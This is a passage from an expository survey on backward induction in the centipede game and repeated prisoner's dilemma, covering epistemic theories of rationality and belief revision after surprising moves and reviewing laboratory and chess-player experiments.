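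A stronger requirement is that Bob believes, at every position, that Ann will choose rationally from there on. He must then rank Ann's plan "pass once, then stop" above "pass twice", because stopping is better for her at move 3. So he stops at move 2. Asheim proves that players can share this requirement in any game of perfect information without ties, and that it leads to the backward-induction outcome. Each player must rule out altogether that the other violates it, which is stronger than giving a violation probability 0.

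Asheim places these requirements on players' beliefs about each other rather than on their choices. This avoids an awkward question in Aumann's theory. If Ann will certainly stop at move 1, it is hard to say what makes it true that she "chooses" to stop at move 3. Following Stalnaker's suggestion, Asheim instead considers what Bob would believe about her next choice if he reached move 2. Asheim points out that this question cannot arise in Aumann's model, where players have knowledge and never revise it. Dekel and Gul report that Binmore, Samet and Stalnaker likewise considered the standard models incomplete.

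Bonanno (2016), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, removed hypothetical choices from the states, so each state specifies only how the game is actually played. He characterised both Nash equilibrium and backward-induction outcomes through the players' beliefs. This approach still needs some assumption about beliefs to replace the off-path strategies in Aumann's model.

### One choice of strategy or a series of choices

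The disagreement can also be put as a question of whether the players each choose a complete strategy once, before play begins, or make a series of choices and learn something between choices. According to de Bruin (2008), in *Common Knowledge of Rationality in Extensive Games*, Aumann's defence of backward induction treats the game as a single event, whereas Reny's rejection of it treats the game as extended in time.

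De Bruin criticises both. He thinks that Aumann combines the one-shot view with a principle of rationality that doesn't fit it. If Bob chooses a strategy only once and knows that Ann will stop at move 1, planning to pass at move 4 does not lower his payoff. To call that plan irrational, one has to imagine him making a separate choice at move 4. Reny allows for separate choices, but de Bruin thinks the players then revise their beliefs in implausible ways. This objection matters for predicting what players will do, but it matters less for Reny's negative claim, which requires only that certainty could break down.

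Aumann might not accept the label, since he wrote in 1998 that whether a choice is rational depends on what the player knows when she makes it. Still, Samet found in his paper on time that much of Aumann's framework doesn't need a sequence of choices. Suppose we call a player irrational if she knows of another strategy that is never worse than hers and might be better. Applying this test at each position that play might reach gives the same result as applying it once, to her whole strategy, before the game. But the test in Aumann's 1998 theorem has to be applied at each position separately.

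The one-shot reading is right for an agent that fixes its whole strategy in advance, though it makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose Bob has to write down his moves before the game. He gives probability 0.9 to Ann stopping at move 1, 0.06 to her passing once and then stopping, and 0.04 to her passing twice. If he writes "stop at move 2", he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If he writes "pass at move 2, stop at move 4", he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.06 × 3 + 0.04 × 6 = 1.32, so he should write "pass". He would make the same choice if he waited until move 2, because the chance that she will pass again is by then 0.04/0.1, or 40 percent, above the threshold of one third.

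Advance planning makes a difference when Bob assigns probability 0 to a pass. His instruction for move 2 then has no effect on his expected payoff, so on the one-shot reading he has no reason to prefer one instruction to another. Substantive rationality would be an extra demand, which could be justified on the grounds that a careful planner prepares for things he is certain won't happen. But he would prepare by asking Stalnaker's question of what he would believe if they did happen.

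An agent that decides at each move has to answer that question as soon as it is surprised. When Bob reaches move 2, he acts on what he believes then, and his initial opinion matters only if he still holds it. Stalnaker's reading therefore suits him better than Aumann's. Backward induction follows only if Ann's pass leaves Bob's expectations about move 3 unchanged. That is an assumption about how he revises his beliefs, and it has to be made separately from the assumption that he is rational.

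What Ann should do depends on when Bob chooses his moves. If he has already fixed them, her pass cannot change them, and she only has to estimate what they are. If he decides at move 2, she has to predict how he will interpret her pass, which may depend on whether he thinks she is following a plan she fixed in advance. If she is, her pass leaves only two possible plans, "pass once, then stop" and "pass twice", so he can use whatever he knows about how she chose her plan to predict her choice at move 3.

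## Whether to read a surprising move as a mistake, a plan or a sign of type

If Ann passes at move 1, Bob should pass too only if he thinks the probability that she will pass again at move 3 is more than one-third. To estimate that probability, he needs to explain why she passed, and game theorists have proposed three main explanations. Ann may have planned to stop and passed by mistake. She may have passed deliberately, as part of a rational plan. Or her pass may be a sign of her type, such as having different payoffs from the ones Bob assumed.

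### Slips that say nothing about later moves

Selten proposed the first explanation in 1975. He supposed that a player's hand may tremble, so that at every position she has a small chance of making a move she did not intend. Trembles at different positions are independent. If Ann planned to stop at moves 1 and 3 but slipped at move 1, a slip at move 3 is still just as unlikely, so Bob should stop.

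The chance of a slip, *e*, doesn't have to be tiny for this to work. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by stopping and can expect 3(1 − *e*) + 6*e* = 3 + 3*e* by passing, so she should plan to stop as long as *e* is below one third. If we work back from there, allowing for every later slip, the same limit is enough at every earlier move, however long the game is. With *e* = 0.1, passing is worth 3.3 to Ann at move 3, 3.29 to Bob at move 2 and about 1.29 to Ann at move 1, while stopping gives them 4, 4 and 2. Rosenthal's rule had a different effect because his players erred more often when their two options were nearly equal. Bob passed at move 2 with a probability of about 0.36, just above the limit, which made it worthwhile for Ann to pass.

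Selten's theory assumes an equilibrium, in which the players already anticipate each other's plans correctly. Ben-Porath's third theorem does without this assumption. In his extended model, a state of the world specifies what the players plan and also what happens at each position when they try to carry out their plans. At the start of the game, the players have common certainty of three things:

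- Everyone is rational.
- Everyone gives some positive probability to every possible ending.
- At every position, everyone thinks that the chance of a mistake at any given later position is at most ε.

If ε is small enough, all players plan to make the backward-induction choices.

The second condition prevents the breakdown of certainty that Reny described. Ann's pass no longer has probability 0, so Bob must update by Bayes' rule, which never gives a positive probability to something he had ruled out. He began certain that Ann is rational, so he remains certain of it and concludes that she slipped. In the same way, the players remain commonly certain at every position of whatever they were commonly certain of at the start, and the argument from move 4 back to move 1 works.

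Ben-Porath's proof also gives a value for ε. Let *k* be the greatest possible number of moves, *R* the largest difference between any two of a player's payoffs, and *r* the smallest. The proof works for any ε below the value that solves

(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)*R* = (1 − ε)ᵏ*r*.

The left side is the most a player could lose on average because somebody might slip later, and the right side is the least she gains on average from the better choice when nobody slips. In the four-move game, *R* is 5 and *r* is 1, so ε must be below about 4.5 percent. In a 100-move game with the same pattern of payoffs, *R* is 101, and the limit falls to about one in 10,000. These limits are very cautious because they must hold for every game with the same *k*, *R* and *r*.

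Unlike Selten, Ben-Porath lets a player believe that someone who has slipped once is more likely to slip again. But the third condition limits how much more likely, and it has to hold after a surprise as well as at the start. Suppose 1,000 Anns all plan to stop at both moves. Of these, 980 are careful and slip once in 100 moves, while 20 are muddled and slip three times out of four. Before the game, the chance of a slip is about 2.5 percent at either move, which is within the limit. But about 25 Anns pass at move 1, and 15 of them are muddled, so the chance that a passing Ann will pass again is about 46 percent, high enough that Bob should now pass too.

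A careful Ann who foresees this will pass on purpose and collect 4 at move 3. The muddled Anns then have the same effect as the committed passers in the reputation models, because a player whose error persists is in effect a different type of player.

Independent slips also become a less plausible explanation as surprising moves accumulate. Suppose the players pass at each of the first 50 moves of the 100-move game. Within Ben-Porath's limit, the probability of 50 independent slips is at most 1 in 10²⁰⁰. By then, any observer would have concluded that the players mean to pass.

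### Expecting rational play from now on

Bob can also leave the pass unexplained and expect sensible play from now on. In 2014 Andrés Perea developed this idea as common belief in future rationality. *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2014) states the condition that players are rational, always believe that the others are rational now and will be later, always believe that the others always believe this, and so on. They hold these beliefs even at positions that nobody expected to reach. After a pass, Bob believes that Ann will be rational at move 3 and will expect him to stop at move 4. He therefore expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops first.

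The condition resembles Balkenborg and Winter's forward knowledge of rationality, but it uses belief instead of knowledge and also covers games with simultaneous moves. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, it prevents surprised players from taking each other for tit-for-tat players. Whatever happened in round one, each player expects the other to defect in round three, so both defect in round two as well, and cooperating in round one gains them nothing.

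Bonanno's own version, like his 2016 paper, does not use strategies. It models only the beliefs that players hold when their turn comes, including beliefs about what will follow each available move. These beliefs may be false. The version assumes that the player who moves at each stage is rational, believes that later players will be rational, believes that they will believe the same of those who move after them, and so on. Under these assumptions, play follows the backward-induction path in games of perfect information without ties.

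Most models use one strategy to describe both what a player intends and what she would do, so they have no room for a player who fails to carry out her plan. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, separate the two by treating Ann's plan as her beliefs about her own moves. They make two assumptions about how players think:

- Every player plans optimally, given what she expects the others to do.
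- At every position, every player is certain that the others will follow their plans from then on, whether or not they have done so before.

If the players have common certainty of both at every position, they all make backward-induction plans. If they also carry out their plans, the game follows the backward-induction path.

After Ann passes, this Bob remains certain that she planned to stop at moves 1 and 3. He concludes that she failed to carry out the first part of her plan but will carry out the second. He never has to give up his view of her plan, because any move she makes could be a departure from it. Battigalli and De Vito write that such a player may "stubbornly neglect the past". Perea had mentioned informally that surprises could be seen as mistakes, and Battigalli and De Vito make that interpretation explicit. Unlike Ben-Porath's players, Bob assigned zero probability to a mistake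 beforehand.

They compare their result with a 2009 proposal by Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper, who judge a player's rationality at each stage by her beliefs at that stage. Ann can therefore choose badly at move 1 and still be rational at move 3. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper derive backward induction from common knowledge that everyone has a stable belief in this kind of rationality, meaning a belief that survives whatever moves the players observe.

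Like Balkenborg and Winter's condition, all of these are consistent but give Bob no reason for his faith in Ann's later choices.

### Passing as part of a plan

Forward induction assumes the opposite, that Ann meant to pass. Bob looks for a rational plan that includes the pass and uses it to predict her next move. *Strong belief and forward induction reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) formalised this as common strong belief in rationality. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, meaning that he remains certain of it until she does something no rational player could do. He also strongly believes the combined claim that she is rational and strongly believes he is rational, and so on through further layers. If a move contradicts a higher layer, he falls back on the highest one that still fits what he has seen.

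In the four-move game the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Bob is rational, so he would stop at move 4.
2. Ann strongly believes that Bob is rational. She can go on believing this if he passes at move 2, because a rational Bob might hope that she will pass again. She therefore expects him to stop at move 4, and she would stop at move 3.
3. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational and reasons as in step 2. Her pass at move 1 doesn't contradict this, because she may expect him to pass at move 2. He therefore expects her to stop at move 3, and he would stop at move 2.
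4. Ann strongly believes that Bob reasons as in step 3, so she stops at move 1.

If she passes anyway, Bob has to conclude that she did not get as far as step 4, but he can keep the rest and still believes that she is rational and expects him to stop at move 4. He thinks she passed because she expected him to believe she might pass twice, and so to pass at move 2. In his view, she underestimated how well he understands her and plans to stop at move 3. He therefore stops at move 2 and gets 4.

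This is the same reply as if he had put the pass down to a slip, although he now thinks it was intentional.

The two approaches lead to the same path in every finite game of perfect information without ties. Battigalli proved in 1997 that the elimination procedure behind forward induction selects the backward-induction path, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi derived the corresponding result about beliefs. According to Battigalli and De Vito, later authors found clearer proofs. The theorem assumes a model rich enough to contain every belief the players might hold about each other.

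The players' plans off the path can still differ. Battigalli and De Vito show this with a game taken from Reny, in which Ann and Bob again take turns to stop or pass. Payoffs like these produce the effect:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 2 |

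By backward induction, both players plan to stop at every turn. But suppose Ann passes and Bob looks for a rational plan behind it. She gave up a certain 2, and stopping at move 3 would give her only 1, so she must intend to pass again, hoping for the 3 she gets if nobody stops. Bob should therefore pass at move 2 and stop at move 4, which gives him 3. Ann can work out that passing would then get her at most 1, so she stops at move 1 and takes the 2. The game ends at move 1 on either account, but Bob plans to stop at move 2 under backward induction and to pass if he would read Ann's pass as part of a rational plan.

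If Ann passes in this game, Bob does better if he explains her move correctly. If she slipped and will stop at move 3, he gets 1 by treating the pass as a mistake and 0 by treating it as a plan. If she is hoping for the 3, he gets 1 by treating it as a mistake and 3 by treating it as a plan.

When the players sometimes move at the same time, how they read a surprising move can change even the path of play. Suppose Ann can either take 2 or go to a concert with Bob. If they go, each separately chooses Chopin or Mozart. If both choose Chopin, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose Mozart, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If their choices differ, they get nothing. If Bob expected Ann to take the 2 and thinks she went to the concert by mistake, he may still expect her to choose Mozart. Fearing this, Ann may well take the 2. But if Bob thinks she went on purpose, he will reason that nobody gives up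 2 to get 1, so she must intend to choose Chopin. He then chooses Chopin too, and if Ann foresees this, she goes to the concert and gets 3.

### When Bob cannot find the plan

Forward induction works only if Bob can think of beliefs that would make Ann's move rational. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) studies common strong belief in rationality in models that need not contain every possible belief. The context of a game may lead players to rule out some beliefs. They may then find no rational explanation for a move, which can allow outcomes that forward induction would otherwise exclude.

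In the earlier game, for example, Ann can take 2 or hand the move to Bob. He can then end the game, which gives her 3, or hand the move back and hope for 5 himself. Normally, if Ann hands him the move, Bob infers that she hopes for the 3, so he still thinks she is rational and ends the game. But suppose everyone takes it for granted that Ann expects Bob to hand the move back. Then a rational Ann would not give up the 2, so if she did, Bob could conclude that she is irrational and hand the move back. Ann therefore takes the 2.

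In the four-move game, restrictions of this kind cannot produce cooperation. Suppose Ann satisfied every layer of the condition and passed at move 1. Her pass would be consistent with Bob's beliefs about her reasoning, so he would stop at move 2. Ann would have foreseen this and stopped at move 1 instead.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, found that forward induction is also sensitive to small disagreements about which payoffs are possible. The players might disagree only about what one thinks the other considers possible, or only about higher-order beliefs of this kind. Ann may then have a good reason for a move that Bob cannot recognise as rational. After such a move he may expect anything of her, which she can exploit.

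Piermont and Zuazo-Garin open with a naval battle of 1597, in which the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin faced more than 120 Japanese warships with 13 of his own. He had chosen a narrow strait where the current reverses abruptly. The Japanese did not consider that the current might reverse, even when they saw a highly skilled commander accept battle at such odds. They attacked, the current turned, and they lost 30 ships. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that backward induction's predictions are robust to small disagreements. Players who treat every surprise as a mistake don't have to find the reason behind it.

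### What a pass can reveal about Ann's type

If Bob is unsure of Ann's payoffs, he may take her pass as evidence about them, though how far he may do so depends on the equilibrium concept. When the payoffs are known, he cannot draw such an inference in Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium. He has seen every move, and he must expect Ann to follow her equilibrium strategy from now on, as if her pass had been a mistake.

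When Ann has a private type, Bob also needs a belief about which type passed. He can calculate it with Bayes' rule if at least one type passes in equilibrium, as the committed passer did. If no type does, sequential equilibrium requires his belief to be the limit of beliefs calculated with Bayes' rule when players make every possible move with positive probability, as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. But one type may be far more likely than another to pass by mistake, so Bob can hold a wide range of beliefs about Ann's type.

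Suppose Ann is selfish with probability 0.9 and generous with probability 0.1. A generous Ann has the same payoffs as a selfish one, except that she gets 5 instead of 3 if Bob stops at move 4. She would therefore pass at move 3, where stopping gives her 4. But if she expects Bob to stop at move 2, she prefers to take 2 at move 1. This game has two very different kinds of sequential equilibrium:

- **Some passing.** A generous Ann always passes. A selfish Ann and Bob each pass as often as they did when Ann might be a committed passer.
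- **No passing.** Both types stop at move 1. If Ann did pass, Bob would think her probably selfish and would stop, so neither type has a reason to pass.

Bob's belief in the second case is justified if a generous Ann is no more than four and a half times as likely to slip as a selfish one. If she were ten times as likely to slip, he should conclude from a pass that Ann is probably generous, and pass too. Sequential equilibrium doesn't determine this ratio. So doubt about Ann's type is not always enough for cooperation, since the result can also depend on what Bob infers from a pass that neither type intended to make.

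The intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, removes some of this freedom. The observer must not attribute a surprising move to a type that could not beat her equilibrium payoff under any sensible reply, if another type could. In the equilibrium without passing, both types of Ann get 2. If Bob replied to a pass by passing, a selfish Ann would get 4 and a generous one 5, so the criterion excludes neither type. It also does not take into account how often Bob must pass for each type to gain, which is more than a quarter of the time for a generous Ann and more than a third for a selfish one.

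Now suppose a selfish Ann gets 5 by stopping at move 1. As long as Bob would stop at move 4, she cannot get more than 4 by passing, so the intuitive criterion requires him to attribute a pass to a generous Ann. Bob then passes too, because a generous Ann will pass again. A generous Ann therefore gets 5 by passing instead of 2, which eliminates the equilibrium without passing. This reasoning is close to forward induction, since Bob asks which type of Ann could have had a good reason to pass. Battigalli and Siniscalchi also used strong belief to characterise the intuitive criterion.

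In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) objects that players in these theories may hold arbitrary beliefs off the path. In one of his examples, a dollar is in a blue box or a yellow box with equal probability. A seller knows which box it is in and names a price for the information. The buyer can pay and open the right box, or refuse and guess, which is worth 50 cents on average. In perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a close relative of sequential equilibrium, the seller's price can be anything from nothing to 50 cents. This is because the buyer may treat every other price as a sign that the money is in the blue box, and so see no reason to pay for the information.

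Milchtaich instead requires a player's choice to be best under every reasonable explanation of how the game reached that point. An explanation is reasonable if it assumes no more departures from the players' strategies than necessary. Under this requirement, the seller can earn only 50 cents.

This requirement also excludes the equilibrium without passing in the original game, where Ann may be selfish or generous. After a pass, Bob could reasonably infer that a selfish Ann departed from her strategy or that a generous Ann did. He should stop if she is selfish and pass if she is generous, so no choice is best under both explanations. The equilibrium with some passing meets the requirement because play reaches every position with positive probability, so there is no surprise to explain. When Ann's payoffs are known, however, the simplest explanation of a pass is a single departure from her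 strategy, so Bob expects her to stop at move 3.

Keeping explanations simple also preserves predictions about later moves. In an example by Kreps and Garey Ramey, player 2 moves between players 1 and 3 without knowing which of them went first. In equilibrium both would quit immediately, so player 2 never moves. If he gets a turn, his equilibrium choice makes sense only if he thinks either player might have gone first and continued. But strategies that make both possible would have each player continue some of the time, so he would have to doubt that the player still to come will quit. Milchtaich avoids this by considering explanations in which only one of them departed from the equilibrium.

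His approach has limits too. Some games have no equilibrium that meets the requirement, so he extends the requirement to sets of strategies that leave some choices open. He also accepts that the simplest explanation is not always the most convincing. For example, if Ann gives up 2 to go to a concert, she has probably also changed her mind about which concert to choose.

### What Bob must believe for cooperation

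Bob can give weight to several explanations at once. Suppose that after Ann passes in the four-move game, he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she slipped, a 30 percent chance that she plans to stop at move 3, and a 40 percent chance that she is a type who will pass again. He should pass, because 40 percent is more than one third. How he divides the other 60 percent between a slip and a plan makes no difference here, since in both cases he expects her to stop at move 3.

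If the players know each other's payoffs and Bob will take any pass as either an isolated slip or a plan consistent with common strong belief in rationality, he stops at move 2. Ann can foresee this, so she stops at move 1. A selfish Ann can rationally pass only if she thinks Bob has at least a one-third chance of passing at move 2. He might pass because he was unsure of her type from the start, or because he began certain of her rationality but was free to conclude anything after a surprise, as in Ben-Porath's first theorem.

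In Battigalli and De Vito's framework, one change to the assumptions gives Bob this freedom. The players still have common certainty at every position that everyone plans optimally, but they now need to be certain only at the start of the game that the others will follow their plans. The possible outcomes are then the ones Ben-Porath found. If Ann departs from her plan once, Bob may decide that she will do so again, and Ann may pass because she expects him to think this.

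## How people play, and what they infer from surprising moves

In experiments with the centipede game, most people pass at the first move. They might pass because they doubt the other player is fully rational, because they care about the other player's payoff, because they reason only a few steps ahead, or by mistake. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have varied the opponents, the payoffs and the length of the game, and some have asked players what they believe.

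### Centipede games for money

In McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), pairs of players took turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a pile of money, which ended the game, or pass, which doubled the pile. According to EconPort, an online economics library, the first player took immediately in only 7 percent of four-move games and 1 percent of six-move games. In games with higher payoffs, the share was 15 percent. Players became more likely to take as the pile grew. Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science (1994), reported that only one of the 138 participants took at every opportunity.

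McKelvey and Palfrey explained these results with a reputation model in which a small percentage of players are altruists and selfish players imitate them in the early moves. The version they fitted to the data also allowed for errors in players' moves and beliefs, according to Wang's *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (2015).

A six-move game that later experimenters used shows how little doubt such a model needs. The payoffs are in dollars:

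| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second player stops at move 2 | 2 | 8 |
| First player stops at move 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Second player stops at move 4 | 8 | 32 |
| First player stops at move 5 | 64 | 16 |
| Second player stops at move 6 | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody stops | 256 | 64 |

At move 1, passing gives the first player 2 if the second player stops and at least 16 if he passes, so she should pass if she thinks the chance that he will pass is above one seventh. The threshold is the same at moves 2 to 5, but it was one third in Ann and Bob's four-move game. In the reputation model, two selfish players both pass at their first moves if there is even one chance in 49 that the first player is committed to passing. But a selfish player in that model has no reason to pass at move 6.

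The effect of higher stakes is harder to interpret. More people may have stopped because they were more careful when a mistake would cost more, or because being generous cost them more.

In a 1996 experiment, *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey kept the total payoff the same wherever the game ended. Passing could no longer make both players better off, and stopping immediately was also the fair outcome. Many people still passed, which altruism does not easily explain. Wang reports that in the best-fitting model, players make errors when trying to choose their best reply.

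Limited depth of reasoning can also account for much of the evidence from ordinary centipede games. Wang reports that Kawagoe and Takizawa reproduced the main features of that evidence without assuming any altruists, using a model in which each player expects the others to reason less deeply than she does. A good fit to the moves alone therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Chess players and their opponents

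In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) gave the six-move game to highly ranked chess players, who are practiced at working backward from later positions. When they played each other, 69 percent stopped at move 1. So did all the Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. Only 7.5 percent of students did, according to *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?*, a teaching page that uses the experiment's data.

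In a second experiment, Palacios-Huerta and Volij brought chess players and students into a laboratory and varied who faced whom. Each person played ten games with changing opponents. Pairs of chess players quickly settled on stopping at move 1. Chess players stopped there less often against students than against each other. Students who faced chess players came close to the backward-induction outcome. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that behavior depends on a player's own rationality and her assessment of the opponent's, rather than on altruism.

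The laboratory results are good evidence that beliefs about the opponent affect when players stop, because only the opponents changed. It is less clear which belief was responsible. A student might expect a chess player to be both more rational and more competitive than another student, and either expectation is a reason to stop.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the field experiment with 206 players at two American chess tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9 percent of first players stopped at move 1. None of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there, whereas all 26 in the earlier experiment did, and this difference is too large to be due to chance.

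First players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, while stopping would have earned them $4. Passing was the more profitable choice at every move except the last. But 37 percent of the players who reached the last move passed there too, which cost them $64 and gave the other player an extra $224. No belief about later play can justify this choice, because the game ends there. It suggests that some of them cared about the other player's payoff or wanted to reward earlier generosity, although some may have made a mistake.

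Levitt and colleagues also tested whether the same people could reason backward. In their "race to 100", two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. For the same reason, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on down to 10. The second player can win by always bringing the total to the next multiple of ten. This strategy works whatever the opponent believes or wants, so altruism and doubts about the opponent interfere much less with the test of backward reasoning.

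In 57 percent of pairs, one player got onto the winning sequence by 10 and stayed on it. The players did much worse when they could add any number from 1 to 10, which makes the winning totals 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89 and 100. Only 13 percent of first players found that solution at their first move. Even experts' success depended on whether the pattern was easy to see.

Fifteen people played both versions of the race without a mistake. Ten of them had the chance to stop at move 1 of the centipede game, and none did. With only ten cases, the true rate of stopping could be as high as a quarter. But these players could clearly reason backward, so limited depth of reasoning does not explain why they passed. Players who showed no skill in the race also passed at very high rates, and Levitt and colleagues found no systematic relationship between performance in the two games.

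### Why the chess experiments disagree

The two field experiments used the same payoffs, and players in both knew they would play the centipede game only once. Levitt and colleagues also had each pair play the race games, but this probably didn't cause the difference in results. Players did not know in advance which other games they would play, and among pairs who started with the centipede game, only 1.9 percent stopped at move 1.

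Another difference is that players in the earlier experiment knew they faced another chess player. Levitt and colleagues did not identify the opponent, but they think players at a tournament probably assumed they faced one anyway. Any remaining doubt could have encouraged passing, though it seems too small to explain such a large gap.

Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating. Towards the end of a tournament, two players may agree to a draw that benefits both, and some agree before a game to split the prize money 60–40. One Grandmaster said of his unseen opponent, "I can trust him. I will continue." These customs could explain why people passed at the American tournaments, but they explain the difference between the experiments only if the customs were weaker or less relevant in the earlier one.

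Different expectations could explain both results. With these payoffs, a selfish player should stop at move 1 only if she is at least six-sevenths sure that the other player would stop at move 2. Someone who expects the other player to apply backward induction may be that sure, while someone who expects chess players to cooperate will not be. Selfish players in both groups could therefore be maximizing their expected payoffs, even though one group stops and the other passes.

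This reading supports the claim that beliefs about the opponent influence stopping, but it also suggests that chess skill does not prove common knowledge of rationality. Wang similarly criticizes both experiments, because an experimenter cannot verify that chess players have common knowledge of rationality or that students lack it. Wang therefore measured players' beliefs instead.

### Learning to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

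If people cooperate because they expect others to cooperate, they should defect earlier after playing with partners who defected first. Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma gave seemingly conflicting results. Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that the final run of mutual defection started earlier as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection came later.

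Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University. In the new experiment, each student played 20 or 30 repeated games of either four or eight rounds, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. The payoffs were either "easy", with a modest temptation to defect and a modest loss from being the only cooperator, or "difficult", with a larger temptation and a larger loss.

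To compare these conditions, Embrey and colleagues calculated how confident a player must be that her partner will cooperate. They simplified the choice to two strategies. One is to defect in every round. The other, known as grim trigger, is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for the rest of the game. The necessary belief is the probability of facing a grim-trigger partner at which both strategies have the same expected payoff:

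belief needed = *ℓ* / (*H* − 1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

Here *H* is the number of rounds, *g* is the gain from defecting rather than cooperating against a cooperator, and *ℓ* is the loss from cooperating rather than defecting against a defector. Both are multiples of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the ten-round game discussed earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that difference is 2, so *g* is 1 and *ℓ* is 0.5. The belief needed is 0.5/8.5, or about 6 percent. Adding rounds makes successful cooperation more valuable, but a grim-trigger player can still be the only cooperator in at most one round.

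The formula gives these values for the four conditions:

| Payoffs | Rounds | Belief needed | Cooperation in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 85% | Fell with experience |
| Difficult | 8 | 39% | Mostly 40–60%, with no clear trend |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | Mostly 40–60%, with no clear trend |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

The two middle rows are the most informative. Backward induction takes twice as many steps in the eight-round game as in the four-round game. If people cooperated mainly because long chains of reasoning are difficult, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. But the players needed nearly the same confidence in their partners in both conditions, and they cooperated at similar rates in round one. This suggests that uncertainty about the partner explains how cooperation starts better than limited depth of reasoning does.

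Concern for the partner's payoff also seems to play a limited role. In most of the earlier experiments, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to that level, although a player who cooperated purely out of generosity would have as much reason to cooperate in the last round as in the first.

Embrey and colleagues attribute the conflicting earlier findings to two kinds of learning. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to use threshold strategies, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until their partner defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. Suppose a player means to cooperate for four rounds but at first often defects too soon. As she learns to carry out her plan, her first defection comes later on average, even if the plan hasn't changed. Meanwhile, players who have already learned to use thresholds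 start to choose earlier ones.

In the eight-round game with easy payoffs, the students' first defection came later on average for much of the experiment, while their last cooperation came earlier. Cooperation in round eight declined steadily over the experiment. In round seven it rose briefly and then fell, and in round six it rose for longer before falling. Cooperation dropped sharply after six rounds when the students were new to the game, and after four or five by the end of the experiment. First-round cooperation had not started to decline by the thirtieth game.

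This is backward induction learned gradually through experience. If a partner is likely to start defecting in round six, the best reply is to start in round five. A player can learn this by playing against such partners, without thinking about what they know of her rationality. In simulations with a learning model fitted to individual players, cooperation kept declining slowly, but in favourable conditions a significant amount could remain even after extensive practice.

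### What players believe after a pass

Moves alone cannot show whether a player changed her mind about her opponent after a surprising move. Wang therefore asked 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh to report their beliefs while they played a three-move centipede game. Each student played 15 rounds and changed partners after every round. For half of them, the total payoff grew if the first two moves were passes. For the other half, it was always 50. In both versions, passing at move 1 was justified only if the first player thought the second would pass with a probability of at least one third. Passing at move 2 was justified only if the second player thought the first would pass again at move 3 with a probability of at least two thirds.

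Players chose their plans in advance. The first player also guessed whether the second would pass. The second player then assigned a probability to each combination of plan and guess the first player might have chosen. If the first player had passed at move 1, Wang told the second player this and asked for new probabilities. Players earned more for accurate predictions.

People did not always choose the best reply to the beliefs they reported, although the share who did was not significantly below 80 percent. They chose the best reply more often when the total payoff was fixed than when it grew. Errors probably account for some of the departures, but this difference suggests that some players in the growing-total game were willing to give up money to increase the total. Players also passed more often in that game. Wang explains this with a model in which some players value the total payoff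 as well as their own, and others know that such players may exist.

Not all second players were certain at the start that the first player was rational, and very few were certain after she passed. A rational first player who passed must have expected the second to pass and planned to stop at move 3, so a second player who strongly believed in the first player's rationality would be 100 percent certain of both. Common strong belief in rationality almost never held by that test, but the test is strict, since a player who reported 95 percent would fail it.

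This result is evidence that second players doubted the other player, but it doesn't show where the doubt came from. Some may have been unsure from the start, as in the reputation models, and others may have lost their certainty after the pass, as in Ben-Porath's model. Wang's results average over both kinds of player.

When the total was fixed, second players became more confident over the 15 rounds that the first player was rational and expected them to stop. No such trend appeared when the total grew. After a pass, second players were somewhat less likely to think the first player rational in the fixed-total game than in the growing-total game, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The difference would make sense, because a pass is harder to see as part of a sensible plan when it cannot benefit both players.

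### Reading a computer's surprising move

In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) tested whether people use an opponent's past move to predict the next one. Fifty students at the University of Groningen played against a computer that often departed from backward induction at its first move. Ghosh and colleagues told the students that the computer always played its best reply to some plan it attributed to them, and that it did not learn from earlier games. The students therefore had no reason to treat a surprising move as a mistake.

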